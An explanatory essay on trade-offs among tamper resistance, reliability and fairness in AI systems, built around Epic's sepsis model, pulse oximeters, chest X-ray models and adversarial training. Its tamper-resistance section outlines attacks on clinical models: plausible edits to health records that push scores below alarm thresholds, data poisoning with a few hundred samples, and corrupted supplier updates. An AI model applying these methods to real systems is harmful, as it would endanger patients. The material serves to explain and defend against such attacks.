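# Trade-offs among tamper resistance, reliability and fairness in deployed AI systems

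## What do tamper resistance, reliability and fairness each require of a deployed AI system?

Hospitals, courts, banks and border agencies use AI systems to help decide who gets treatment, bail, a loan or entry. People whose lives or rights depend on these systems need them to be hard to manipulate (tamper resistance), to fail rarely (reliability) and to serve different groups comparably well (fairness). Researchers mostly study and test these properties separately, but improving one can damage another. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of the risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), includes all three among the characteristics of a trustworthy system and warns that pursuing several at once usually involves trade-offs.

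### A sepsis alarm

Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure caused by the body's harmful reaction to an infection. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites research linking each hour's delay in treatment to a 4% rise in mortality. Hospitals therefore want a warning before the condition is obvious, and many use software to provide it.

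The most widespread example is a sepsis model from Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software. Every 15 minutes, version 2 of the model computes a score from 0 to 100 from a patient's age, diagnoses, vital signs, laboratory results and medications. The hospital picks a threshold, called the operating point, and a score above it alerts staff. The model is a gradient-boosted tree ensemble, a long series of small decision trees in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. Each hospital trains the model on data from its own past patients before using it.

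Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed the model through 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems, where between 2.2% and 7.1% of encounters involved sepsis. For comparison, they set the threshold at each site so that the model caught 60% of the cases. At that setting, 13% to 26% of flagged encounters involved sepsis, so most alarms were false, and 40% of cases went unflagged. These results are ordinary for a rare condition, and a hospital can change the balance between false alarms and missed cases only by moving the threshold or improving the model.

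### Tamper resistance

Tamper resistance is how hard it is to change a system's behaviour deliberately. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's taxonomy of attacks (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), lists six things an attacker may control or reach: the inputs, the training data, its labels, the model's parameters, its source code, and the ability to query the model. These give a hospital four places to guard: inputs, training data, model files and updates, and access paths.

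Tamper resistance includes attack robustness, which means that the model stays correct when an attacker alters its input within a stated limit. The limit might be a small change to each pixel for a photograph, but for a health record it has to be something like clinical plausibility, because a potassium reading that no living person could have would reveal the tampering. An attacker could defeat the sepsis alarm without changing the model by editing a laboratory value so that a sick patient scores below the threshold. *SurvAttack* (2024) presents such an attack on models that rank patients by urgency. It makes small, clinically plausible changes to a health record, choosing those that disturb the ranking most while attracting the least notice, and it works without knowledge of the model's internals. *Identify Susceptible Locations in Medical Records via Adversarial Attacks* (2018) describes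 an attack on a model that predicts death in hospital. The attack succeeded on most records, and the most susceptible entries were the latest values for blood carbon dioxide, albumin and glucose.

Poisoning happens earlier, when someone inserts or alters training records so that the model learns a false association, which then looks like anything else it has learned. Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026), in *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, reviewed 41 security studies and concluded that 100 to 500 poisoned samples can be enough, with attacks typically succeeding at least 60% of the time. They found that success depends on the number of poisoned samples rather than their share of the data, so a larger training set offers little protection. Dutta and colleagues' hospitals trained their sepsis model on about 250,000 encounters, so 250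 poisoned records would be one in a thousand. But the review's findings do not carry over directly to that model, because they come from language models, image classifiers and reinforcement learning agents, which work differently from a tree ensemble reading a table of vital signs. The review's health care attack scenarios are also hypothetical.

The model file and its updates are a third target. An attacker can change the parameters directly or insert malicious code into a software library the model depends on. Epic told Wong and colleagues that 95 organisations, running 731 hospitals, used version 2 in August 2025. A corrupted update from a supplier on that scale could reach far more patients than a corrupted record in one ward. Inspection offers limited help because, as Vassilev and colleagues point out, organisations may be unable to audit a model's weights for hidden behaviour as programmers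 can often audit open-source code.

Access paths are the accounts, network connections, query interfaces and attached devices through which someone can reach the system. One example is the Contec CMS8000, a bedside monitor that displays vital signs. *Contec CMS8000 Contains a Backdoor*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), describes a hidden function with a fixed internet address in every firmware version its analysts examined. SC Media's *Backdoor in Contec CMS8000 monitors may allow faulty patient readings* reports a US government warning that intruders could run code on the monitor and alter its configuration, which could lead staff to respond wrongly to a patient's condition. But researchers at the security company Claroty judged the function an insecure design rather than a deliberate backdoor. Deliberate or not, the flaw gives an intruder a way to change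 the inputs to a sepsis alarm's model if the monitor feeds the patient's record.

Resisting tampering is different from detecting it afterwards. A hospital can refuse an altered file if it checks a cryptographic signature before installing an update. Comparing this month's alarms with last year's can also show that something has changed, but only after the system has been used on patients. Abtahi and colleagues estimate, from judgement rather than measurement, that poisoning would commonly go unnoticed for 6 to 12 months. Wong and colleagues' study at the University of Michigan covered 32,642 encounters in four months, and at that rate the delay would span roughly 49,000 to 98,000 encounters. Detection is slow partly because a poisoned model that fails one demographic group produces errors that resemble familiar health disparities. Privacy law also restricts the comparisons of records across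 patients and institutions that might expose the pattern.

Detecting maliciously altered inputs is also not an easy substitute for withstanding them. Vassilev and colleagues cite a result by the security researcher Florian Tramèr that building a detector for such inputs is equivalent to building a classifier that withstands them. A hospital that cannot build such a classifier therefore should not count on building a detector instead.

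Tuovinen and Halunen (2024), in *What Is an AI Vulnerability, and Why Should We Care*, searched six incident databases in November 2023 for cases in which someone deliberately exploited a weakness in an AI component and caused demonstrable harm. They found six that met all their criteria, including a $77 million tax fraud in China that defeated a facial recognition check. None involved a hospital. They inferred that the problem was then small, but warned that the databases were patchy and defined vulnerabilities loosely. The case for tamper resistance in medicine rests mainly on demonstrated weaknesses and the harm an attack could do, and much less on recorded injuries to patients.

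### Reliability

Reliability is the probability that a system performs as required, under stated conditions, for a stated time or number of uses. The sepsis alarm can fail to perform as required in two ways. A miss, or false negative, occurs when a patient develops sepsis without a prior alarm. A false alarm, or false positive, is an alarm for a patient who does not develop sepsis.

The model can also fail to provide a usable score. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count is available. At Michigan, 30.1% of sepsis cases met the diagnostic criteria within that hour and without a blood count, and Wong and colleagues excluded them. The 60% sensitivity therefore applies to the remaining 70%, or about 42 alarms for every 100 septic patients. An alarm could have gained little time for people who were already septic within an hour of arrival, but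 staff who see the 60% figure ought to know that it excludes these patients.

A failure rate is the number of failures divided by the number of opportunities to fail, so it depends on what counts as an opportunity. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* evaluates a model that scores a patient up to 96 times a day. With the threshold at 25, and counting each hospital stay once, 14.5% of the patients flagged developed sepsis. Counting each score separately, the figure for the same model and patients was about 4%, or roughly 24 false alerts for every true one. A nurse's experience is closer to the second figure, unless the hospital silences repeat alarms.

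The rate also depends on how sepsis is defined, because an alarm can be correct under one definition and false under another. Dutta and colleagues studied 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts hospital group. Of these, 2.9% met Sepsis-3, the definition most common in clinical research, but only 1.2% met a definition based on the standard for US hospital quality reporting.

The hardest part of reliability to maintain after deployment is performance "under stated conditions". The threshold that caught 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so a hospital that copied another's setting could get very different results from the alarm. The model did better at sites where more cases began in the emergency department and worse at large referral centres with sicker, longer-staying patients. Conditions also change over time within a hospital, and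 the alarm itself can change them. Sepsis-3 counts a case only if the patient had a culture taken and received antibiotics, so an alarm that prompts a doctor to order both may help create the case it predicted and make the model look more accurate than it is. Wong and colleagues found no significant change in sepsis rates after the new model went live, which is reassuring but indirect evidence against this effect. Dutta and colleagues ruled the effect out by hiding the scores from clinicians, and saw no drift over less than six months.

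The acceptable failure rate depends on how much harm a failure does. A spam filter that misses 18% of spam is a nuisance. At one threshold, Dutta and colleagues' model caught 82.4% of sepsis cases and missed about 18%, or about 1,000 septic encounters over the study period. It would also have flagged some 37,000 encounters without sepsis, a false positive rate of 19.3%.

Life-critical use changes the balance between misses and false alarms as well as the overall tolerance for error. If a patient has probability p of sepsis, an alarm is worth raising when p times the harm of a miss exceeds (1 − p) times the harm of a false alarm. If a miss is 20 times as harmful, the threshold is 1/21, just under 5%. A hospital with those priorities should accept many false alarms for each true one. It cannot accept an unlimited number, because staff who hear too many stop responding, and ignoring a true alarm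 has the same effect as missing the case. The lower the failure rate a hospital demands, the more cases it needs to test to show that the system meets that rate.

All these rates describe patients as they happen to arrive. An adversary does not wait for an unlucky patient. Write f(x) for the model's decision on record x and y for the truth. The ordinary failure rate is

Pr[ f(x) ≠ y ], with x drawn from the hospital's usual patients.

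The failure rate under attack is

Pr[ some x′ within distance ε of x has f(x′) ≠ y ],

where ε is the limit on how far the attacker can alter a record. Since the attacker may also leave the record alone, the rate under attack can never be lower than the ordinary one, and it can be far higher. A model might err on one patient in a thousand and yet have an error within easy reach of almost every record. A test on randomly chosen patients would never reveal it. Common safeguards break down in the same way. Repeating a blood test protects against a random slip in the laboratory, because the same slip seldom happens twice. It does not protect against an intruder who can edit both results.

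### Fairness

Fairness means comparable treatment or outcomes across groups of people, measured by a named criterion. Equity, which aims for comparable outcomes, can require unequal treatment. Liu, Ning and colleagues (2023) argue in *A translational perspective towards clinical AI fairness* that medicine should pursue equity because age and sex can bear on diagnosis and treatment, so a difference between groups is not in itself a bias. At Mass General Brigham, septic patients had a median age of 69, compared with 55 for the other patients. A sepsis alarm that ignored age would lose useful information and might work less well for older patients.

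The common criteria are all based on four counts: septic patients with an alarm (true positives) and without one (false negatives), and non-septic patients with an alarm (false positives) and without one (true negatives). The true positive rate, or sensitivity, is the share of septic patients who get an alarm. The false positive rate is the share of non-septic patients who get one. The positive predictive value is the share of alarms that are correct. For example, a model might have the same sensitivity and positive predictive value in two groups of 1,000 patients, A and B, with sepsis twice as common in B.

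| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 100 | 200 |
| Detected | 80 | 160 |
| Missed | 20 | 40 |
| False alarms | 80 | 160 |
| No sepsis and no alarm | 820 | 640 |
| True positive rate | 80% | 80% |
| Positive predictive value | 50% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 8.9% | 20% |
| Share of all patients with an alarm | 16% | 32% |
| Accuracy | 90% | 80% |

Equal opportunity requires a model to detect the same share of true cases in each group, which this model does. Demographic parity requires positive decisions at the same rate in each group, and here the model fails, raising alarms for 16% of one group and 32% of the other. That failure matters little for a sepsis alarm, because equal alarm rates would mean missing patients in the group with more sepsis or raising needless alarms in the group with less. Demographic parity makes more sense for hiring or admissions, where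 the law may even require it.

Worst-group accuracy is the model's accuracy on the group it serves worst, in this case 80%. It stops a good average from hiding a bad result, but it can mislead when a condition is rare. Alberola, Copado and colleagues (2026) warn in *From Biomedical Datasets to Fairness-Aware Recommendations* that a model can be highly accurate overall while detecting few of the cases. At Mass General Brigham, where 3.6% of men and 2.4% of women had sepsis, a model that never raised an alarm would miss every case but still have a worst-group accuracy by sex of 96.4%.

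### Why the criteria conflict

The false positive rates in the table, 8.9% and 20%, do not come from a flaw in the model. The other numbers force them. In a population of N people with prevalence p, the model produces N × p × TPR true positives and N × (1 − p) × FPR false positives, where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. A positive predictive value of PPV means that there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false alarms for each true one. Put these together and N cancels:

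FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR.

*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) uses this identity, with the true positive rate written as one minus the miss rate. With a PPV of 50%, the middle term is 1, so the false positive rate is 0.1/0.9 × 0.8 = 8.9% for group A and 0.2/0.8 × 0.8 = 20% for group B. The identity also holds in real data. Michigan's figures in Wong and colleagues' study (prevalence of 4.1% after exclusions, PPV of 13%, sensitivity of 60%) give a false positive rate of 17%, which matches the reported specificity of 83%.

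To bring group B's false positive rate down to 8.9%, a hospital must accept either lower sensitivity in that group or a predictive value that differs between groups. If it keeps the predictive value at 50%, sensitivity in group B falls from 80% to about 36%, and the model detects 71 septic patients instead of 160. Keeping sensitivity at 80% would take a more discriminating model for group B. An alarm would then mean a 69% chance of sepsis in group B and a 50% chance in the other group, so a doctor would have reason to treat identical alarms differently.

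Chouldechova was writing about COMPAS, a risk score that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. ProPublica journalists had shown that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be rated high-risk. The company behind the score replied, also correctly, that a high-risk rating was equally accurate for both groups. Because 51% of Black and 39% of white defendants in the Florida data reoffended within two years, no imperfect score could satisfy both sides.

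Fairness criteria can conflict at any threshold, and also when a system reports risk scores without applying one. In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) considered three conditions: that a score of 30% mean a 30% chance in each group (calibration), that people who have the condition receive the same average score in each group, and that people who lack it do so too. They proved that all three can hold only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal prevalence. Let p be a group's prevalence, y the average score of people with the condition, and x the average score of those without it. Calibration makes the average score in a group equal its prevalence, so p = p × y + (1 − p) × x, or p × (1 − y) = (1 − p) × x. Two groups with different values of p can share the same x and y only if x = 0 and y = 1, which is perfect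 prediction. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that scores that nearly meet all three conditions require nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal prevalence. The result also applies to a doctor who estimates risks by hand.

The size of the conflict in a given hospital depends on the difference in prevalence and on how good the model is. If Dutta and colleagues' model had the same sensitivity (82.4%) and predictive value (11.4%) for both sexes, the recorded sepsis rates would imply false positive rates of about 24% for men and 16% for women. Part of a recorded difference in sepsis rates may be spurious, since a definition based on cultures and antibiotics leaves out people whom doctors never treated. The theorems don't determine which criterion should give way. For a sepsis alarm, there is a good case for protecting equal opportunity first, because a missed case can kill, while a false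 alarm usually leads to a test and takes some of a nurse's time. In a court, where a false positive may keep someone in jail, the priority could well be the reverse.

### Where the three properties meet

The three properties often support one another. Tuovinen and Halunen note that an attacker who poisons training data can make a fair model biased, so fairness depends on security. But measures that protect one property can also weaken another, as in these examples.

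| Pair | Conflict | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Tamper resistance and reliability | A model optimised to withstand attack may be less accurate on ordinary cases | Vassilev and colleagues |
| Tamper resistance and fairness | The same optimisation may worsen fairness between groups | Vassilev and colleagues |
| Reliability and fairness | Forcing equal performance across groups may make a model less stable and less able to generalise | Liu and colleagues |

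## Can a system be reliable on average and still fail some groups?

An average weights each group by its size, so a model can fail a small group badly while its overall score barely changes. *Fair and robust early readmission risk prediction from electronic health records* (Lu and Xu, 2026) uses about 98,000 records of diabetic patients from US hospitals, of which 76,099 belong to white patients and 641 to Asian patients. If a model's error rate among the Asian patients rose from 10% to 30%, its overall error rate would rise by only 0.13 percentage points. An average can also hide failures in large groups if errors in opposite directions cancel out or the metric doesn't count the errors that do harm.

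### Pulse oximeters

A pulse oximeter is a clip that shines red and infrared light through a fingertip. Blood absorbs the two wavelengths in different proportions depending on how much oxygen it carries, and the device uses the ratio to estimate oxygen saturation. Any AI model that takes an oximeter's readings as input inherits its errors.

*The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters* (Martin, Doidge and colleagues, 2026) tested five oximeter models that England's National Health Service had supplied to COVID-19 patients at home. The researchers recruited 903 ventilated adults in 24 intensive care units and deliberately over-represented people with darker skin. Staff took oximeter readings just before drawing a routine arterial blood sample, which gave the true oxygen saturation. The researchers measured skin tone with a spectrophotometer, whereas many earlier studies had relied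 on recorded race or colour charts.

Across 11,018 paired measurements, readings averaged 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher for dark skin than for light skin at the same true saturation. Even this small difference can matter, because the home scheme told patients to seek medical help at a reading of 94% or below. When true saturation was 92% or less, the devices read above 94% in 1.2% to 26.9% of cases for light skin and 7.6% to 62.2% for dark skin, depending on the model.

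A small shift has a large effect when many readings fall near a threshold. Suppose a device reads half a point too low for one group and half a point too high for another, with the same random error (a standard deviation of 2 points) in both. For a patient with a true saturation of 91%, a normal distribution gives these figures:

| | Lighter skin | Darker skin |
|---|---|---|
| Average error (points) | −0.5 | +0.5 |
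| Root mean square error (points) | 2.06 | 2.06 |
| Chance of a reading above 94% | 4.0% | 10.6% |

The international standard for oximeters uses root mean square error, which combines systematic and random error. In this example, that error is identical for both groups, although the device misses low oxygen more than twice as often in one. Martin and colleagues likewise found no consistent pattern by skin tone in this metric. They also found fewer false alarms among patients with darker skin, so the devices were not worse for them on every measure.

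The patients were critically ill, and poor circulation in the fingers can increase the effect of skin tone, so the gap may be smaller at home. But *Racial bias and reproducibility in pulse oximetry among medical and surgical inpatients* also found more undetected low oxygen among Black than white patients outside intensive care, on the general wards of US veterans' hospitals.

The error can also distort a diagnosis. Sleep clinics often grade sleep apnoea, in which breathing repeatedly weakens or stops, by counting the disturbances that lower blood oxygen. *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (2026) reports that Ali Azarbarzin and colleagues at Mass General Brigham checked this method in two cohorts. The share of airflow disturbances with the required 4% drop in oxygen was 20% to 21% lower in Black participants than in white ones, while scoring by heart rate showed no comparable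 difference. Among Black participants, the heart-rate measure was associated with cardiovascular events or death, but the oxygen measures had no significant association. This suggests that the oximeter missed disease in Black participants, rather than that they had less of it.

*Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes*, a systematic review, concluded that undetected low blood oxygen is probably more common in Black patients and that patients who have it do worse. It found too few comparable studies to draw firm conclusions about racial and ethnic disparities in the resulting harm.

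### Chest X-rays

Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, trained neural networks on three public collections of X-rays, separately and then combined into a set of 707,626 images from 129,819 patients. The networks predicted labels, including "no finding", which means the image shows no disease. The underdiagnosis rate is the share of ill patients a model labels "no finding".

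The models did well by the usual measure, the area under the curve (AUC), with averages between 0.805 and 0.859. AUC is the probability that a model scores a random patient with a condition above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But in the largest collection, from Boston, the model underdiagnosed women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and people on Medicaid, the US public insurance for those with low incomes, more often than other patients. Underdiagnosis was often even more common among patients who belonged to two of these groups. For example, the model missed illness more often in Hispanic women than in white women.

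The groups with more missed illness also had fewer false diagnoses. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues took this as evidence that the models were biased towards calling these patients healthy, because images that were just harder to read would have produced more errors of both kinds. Part of the pattern has a less troubling explanation. If a disease is rare in a group, a well-calibrated model gives its members lower scores, and a single threshold for everyone then misses a larger share of that group's cases. Far fewer patients under 20 were ill, so this probably accounts for some of the age gap. The models favoured women over men and younger patients over older ones when judged by how often a "no finding" label was wrong, which is another example of fairness criteria conflicting.

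A later analysis is harder to explain this way. The review *Artificial intelligence for chest radiography* reports that Glocker and colleagues set one threshold to give a 20% false positive rate overall, then measured the true positive rate minus the false positive rate in each group. This difference falls only when the sum of the false positive and false negative rates rises. Relative to the average across groups, it was 10.7% to 11.6% lower for Black patients for detecting fluid around the lungs, and 6.8% to 7.8% lower for women for the "no finding" label.

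Newer models still have this problem. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, studied CheXzero, which learns from X-rays paired with radiologists' reports and needs no disease labels. On 666 test images, it matched or beat three radiologists at detecting three conditions, with AUCs of 0.917 to 0.938, but its underdiagnosis rates differed more between groups than the radiologists' did. On a Spanish collection, the gap between men and women exceeded 5 percentage points for 31 of 48 findings. Some of those findings had little more than 100 examples, so the largest gaps are uncertain, but a difference across so many findings is unlikely to be chance.

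### Epic's sepsis model

The sepsis alarm's average performance concealed large differences between hospitals. Epic released the first version in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The company reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 from three sites. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled independent studies with a total cohort of 922,754 and found an AUC of 0.65. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites external validations with AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. The best-known validation, by Wong, Otles and colleagues at the University of Michigan in 2021, found an AUC of 0.63. At the threshold they tested, the model missed 67% of patients with sepsis.

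The second version performed better than the first when Wong and colleagues (2026) ran both on the same patients at four health systems, with AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92 against 0.65 to 0.84. They also audited the second version by age, sex, race and ethnicity. Its performance varied with each group's underlying sepsis rate, and they saw no major deviation that suggested an independent effect of any of these characteristics.

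This is good news, with two reservations. First, the audit compared AUCs, which measure how well a model ranks patients within a group. Two groups can have the same AUC but very different miss rates at the hospital's chosen threshold, much as the oximeters had similar overall accuracy but different miss rates. Second, Sepsis-3 leaves out patients whom doctors never treated, so the audit cannot show whether the model misses the same patients as the doctors do, even if most of those patients belong to one group.

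### Pedestrian detection

The same question arises in driving, where failing to detect a pedestrian can be fatal. In *Bias Behind the Wheel*, Li, Chen and colleagues tested eight pedestrian detectors on 8,311 street images in which they had labelled people by age, sex and skin tone. The detectors' miss rate was about 20 percentage points higher for children than for adults. A 2023 version of the paper also reported a gap of about 7.5 points between people with darker and lighter skin, which widened in dim, low-contrast scenes.

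The evidence on age is stronger because it rests on 20,115 labelled people, compared with 3,513 for skin tone. The detectors were published research models, not the proprietary systems in cars on the road. Those systems may combine cameras with radar or laser sensors, which do not depend on skin tone but could still have difficulty detecting children because of their small size.

### How a model comes to fail one group

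The simplest cause is a shortage of examples. Training usually minimises average error, and learning patterns that apply to only 641 of 98,000 records does little to reduce it. *Addressing fairness in artificial intelligence for medical imaging* (Ricci Lara, Echeveste and Ferrante, 2022) cites a model for diabetic eye disease whose training data were severely imbalanced by skin tone. It was 73% accurate for light-skinned patients and 60.5% accurate for dark-skinned patients. More images of dark-skinned patients might well help here.

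If a sensor measures one group less accurately, training a model on more of its readings will not correct the error. *Cause, effect, and remediation of melanin-associated bias in pulse oximetry* (Benner, Goel and Rea, 2026) links the oximeter's error in dark-skinned patients to light sources that emit a range of wavelengths. Melanin absorbs some of those wavelengths more than others, so the light that reaches these patients' blood has a different mix of wavelengths from the one the device assumes.

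Labels can also contain errors, especially when they record what doctors did instead of what patients had. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* describes a widely used algorithm that chose patients for extra care by predicting their healthcare costs. Cost was a poor proxy for illness, so the algorithm underestimated the needs of Black patients. Correcting the proxy substantially raised the proportion of Black patients selected. The X-ray collections have a related weakness because software extracted their labels from clinical reports. If a radiologist overlooked a disease, the patient is labeled healthy, and a model that makes the same mistake is scored as correct. This kind of bias is especially hard to find because the test data contain it too.

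A model can also learn a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not a sign of the disease itself. The first Epic model used antibiotic orders as a predictor of sepsis. Doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so the model could score well by flagging the patients they suspected, and would then be least useful for patients they had overlooked. Wong and colleagues list this among the likely reasons for its poor performance elsewhere.

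A model can use demographic characteristics as shortcuts even when they are left out of its input. Yang and colleagues froze CheXzero and trained a simple classifier on its internal representation of 480 X-rays. The classifier identified female patients with an AUC of 0.92 and Black patients with an AUC of 0.78, whereas three experienced radiologists identified race only marginally better than chance. The finding shows that information about race is available to CheXzero, but does not prove that the model relies on it when diagnosing disease.

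### Does fairness carry over to another hospital?

A developer can often close the performance gap between groups on the data used to build a model. In *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI in Real-World Generalization* (2024), Yang, Zhang and colleagues tested whether it stays closed at new sites. They examined models for X-rays, skin images and eye scans, using data that included six chest X-ray collections from around the world. Methods that removed demographic shortcuts balanced accuracy and fairness well where the model had been trained, but often not at new sites. Models that encoded less demographic information tended to remain fairer there, so developers can select for such models when they have no data from the hospital that will use them.

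Fairness fails to carry over partly because an error rate depends on the patients and the threshold as well as the model. The sepsis alarm, for instance, needed very different thresholds at Michigan and Emory, so a pair of thresholds that equalised detection for two groups at one hospital would not necessarily do so at the other. The direction of a gap can also change. When Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues trained a model on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health, whose hospital admits only patients with illnesses under study there, men, rather than women, had the higher underdiagnosis rate.

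Researchers are trying to build models whose fairness holds up better under new conditions. Lu and Xu generate synthetic records to fill gaps in the training data and push the model towards features that predict readmission consistently. They trained on one racial group at a time and tested on the other three. Compared with other methods, theirs raised AUC by about 2 percentage points and cut two measures of unfairness by more than a quarter. However, all the patients came from one dataset, collected between 1999 and 2008, so the study tested transfer between racial groups, not to a new hospital. For now, a hospital has to test a model on its own patients to know whether it treats them fairly.

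### Must equal errors cost accuracy?

There is a simple argument that requiring equal error rates across groups can never improve accuracy. Without the requirement, a developer can choose the most accurate model that could be built from the available data. The requirement excludes some of the possible models. If the most accurate one is excluded, the developer has to use a less accurate one. If it isn't, accuracy stays the same.

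In medicine, equalising detection rates between groups can mean missing more sick patients. Suppose an alarm has a false positive rate of 10% in both groups but detects 90% of cases in group A and only 75% in group B, and nobody can improve it for B. The hospital can equalise detection by making the alarm worse for A. For about 19% of A's patients, it would ignore the model and raise an alarm at random one time in ten. Group A's detection rate would fall to 75%, while its false positive rate would stay at 10%. Of every 100 sick patients in group A, 25 would go undetected instead of 10, with no benefit to group B.

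Philosophers call this levelling down, which means achieving equality by harming the better-off without helping anyone else. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues doubt that it is ethically desirable, and Ricci Lara and colleagues point out that it may violate the medical principle of doing no harm. The objection is strong in a case like the one above but weaker when the worse-served group gains something, which is more common. In the medical imaging studies that Ricci Lara and colleagues examined, fairness methods occasionally helped or harmed every group, but frequently improved results for the disadvantaged group at another's expense. Whether that trade-off is acceptable depends on how much each group gains or loses, and equal error rates do not settle it.

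Setting a separate threshold for each group avoids deliberate randomness, but it has practical problems. With the categories in the Boston X-ray data (two sexes, five age bands, six racial groups and three types of insurance), a hospital would need 180 thresholds, many of them estimated from only a few patients. Self-reported race is also an inconsistent basis for a medical decision. Azarbarzin's team rejects race-specific diagnostic thresholds and wants measurements that are accurate for everyone.

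A hospital can also help the worse-served group without making miss rates equal across groups. In the oximeter example, raising the alert level from 94% to 95% for all patients would cut the chance of missing a saturation of 91% from 10.6% to 4.0% for darker skin, and from 4.0% to 1.2% for lighter skin. The ratio between the two miss rates would grow, but both groups would have fewer missed cases, along with more false alarms.

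The argument for a trade-off treats the data as fixed, but developers can often change it. In *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent*, Smith, Harvey and colleagues (2026) studied this in US property tax, which counties levy on a home's estimated value, using 26 million sales from 95% of counties. Assessors with little information tend to guess too close to the local average, which overvalues cheap homes and undervalues expensive ones. Owners of cheap homes then pay a higher share of their home's value in tax, and the study's fairness measures track the size of this disparity.

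In their first experiment, Smith and colleagues compared a model using three characteristics of a property with one using all those available in the county's data. Accuracy and fairness both changed significantly in 908 of 2,059 counties, and both improved in 907 of those. In the second, they added public census data about the neighbourhood to existing assessments. Changes were significant in 238 of 1,619 counties, of which 229 improved on both measures and nine showed a trade-off.

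The mathematics explains why the two usually rose together. For models A and B with the same average error, the gain in fairness from switching to B is proportional to

(Var_B − Var_A) + (MSE_A − MSE_B),

where Var is the variance of a model's predictions and MSE its mean squared error. Better information tends to spread the predictions out, so that cheap homes get lower values and expensive homes higher ones, and it also reduces the error. Both terms are then positive. But accuracy can improve without fairness. In Cook County, Illinois, owners of the most expensive fifth of homes appealed their assessments at four times the rate of owners of the cheapest fifth. Successful appeals correct real errors, but mostly for the wealthy, so they can make the tax more accurate and less fair at once.

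These results do not refute the argument for a trade-off, because the counties started from crude models with much room to improve. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that trade-offs may be more common where assessors already make the best use of their data. Their fairness measure also compares each home's assessment with its sale price. It does not require equal error rates between groups of people, which is the kind of rule that most often conflicts with accuracy.

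Medical systems can also be improved when the weakness lies in the measurement. *Laser-based pulse oximetry eliminates pigmentation effects on oxygen saturation measurements* reports a pilot study of an oximeter that uses lasers instead of light-emitting diodes. Conventional devices read progressively higher for darkly pigmented participants as their oxygen fell, while the laser device showed almost no difference by pigmentation. The laser device is still a prototype and is not approved for clinical use.

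## Why can protecting a model against altered inputs make its errors less equal?

The most widely used defence against altered inputs is adversarial training. The developer alters training examples in whatever way most misleads the model, then trains the model to classify them correctly. This makes attacks less effective, but it also causes extra mistakes on ordinary inputs, often on the kinds the model already classified least accurately.

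Ordinary training searches for the model f with the lowest average loss, where the loss L(f(x), y) is a number that grows as the output for input x gets further from the truth y. Adversarial training searches for the model with the lowest average loss after an attack:

min over f of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f(x + δ), y) ].

Here δ is the alteration, ε is the limit on its size, and E is the average over training examples. The inner maximum represents an attacker who picks the most damaging alteration within the limit, and the outer minimum represents the developer, who picks the model that best withstands it. Setting ε to zero gives ordinary training.

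Developers can't compute the inner maximum exactly for a large neural network, so they usually approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD makes the small change to each pixel or number that would raise the loss fastest, moves the result back within the limit if necessary, and repeats. Developers update the model on the altered examples and then generate new ones, because the most damaging alterations change as the model does.

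The formula averages over all examples regardless of group, so a model can score well by withstanding attacks on many easy cases while doing worse on the hard ones.

### Cats and cars

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021) measured this effect in *To be Robust or to be Fair* using CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small photographs. Each of its ten classes has the same number of images, so a shortage of examples in some classes cannot explain the result. They trained the same type of network with and without adversarial training, against an attacker who could change each colour value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. The table gives error rates for the two hardest and two easiest classes.

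| | Cat | Dog | Ship | Car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images, ordinary training | 11.3% | 10.0% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Unaltered images, adversarial training | 34.8% | 26.9% | 6.4% | 6.1% |
| Attacked images, ordinary training | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Attacked images, adversarial training | 82.7% | 66.4% | 40.8% | 34.3% |

The defence raised the error rate on unaltered images most for cats, by 23.5 percentage points. It also helped least with cat images under attack, 82.7% of which the model still misclassified. For cars, the error rate on unaltered images rose by 4.3 points, and the error rate under attack fell to 34.3%.

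Whether the errors became less equal depends partly on the measure used. On unaltered images, the gap in error rates between cats and cars grew from 9.5 to 28.7 points, but the ratio fell slightly, from 6.3 to 5.7, because the error rate on cars had been so low. When mistakes do serious harm, the gap is usually the better measure because it reflects how many more mistakes the model makes, here 235 more per 1,000 cat images and 43 more per 1,000 car images.

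Xu and colleagues saw a similar pattern with a larger network, with photographs of house numbers, and with a different way of measuring the size of an alteration. They also saw it with randomised smoothing, a defence that averages a model's answers over noisy copies of the input, so the effect is not limited to PGD.

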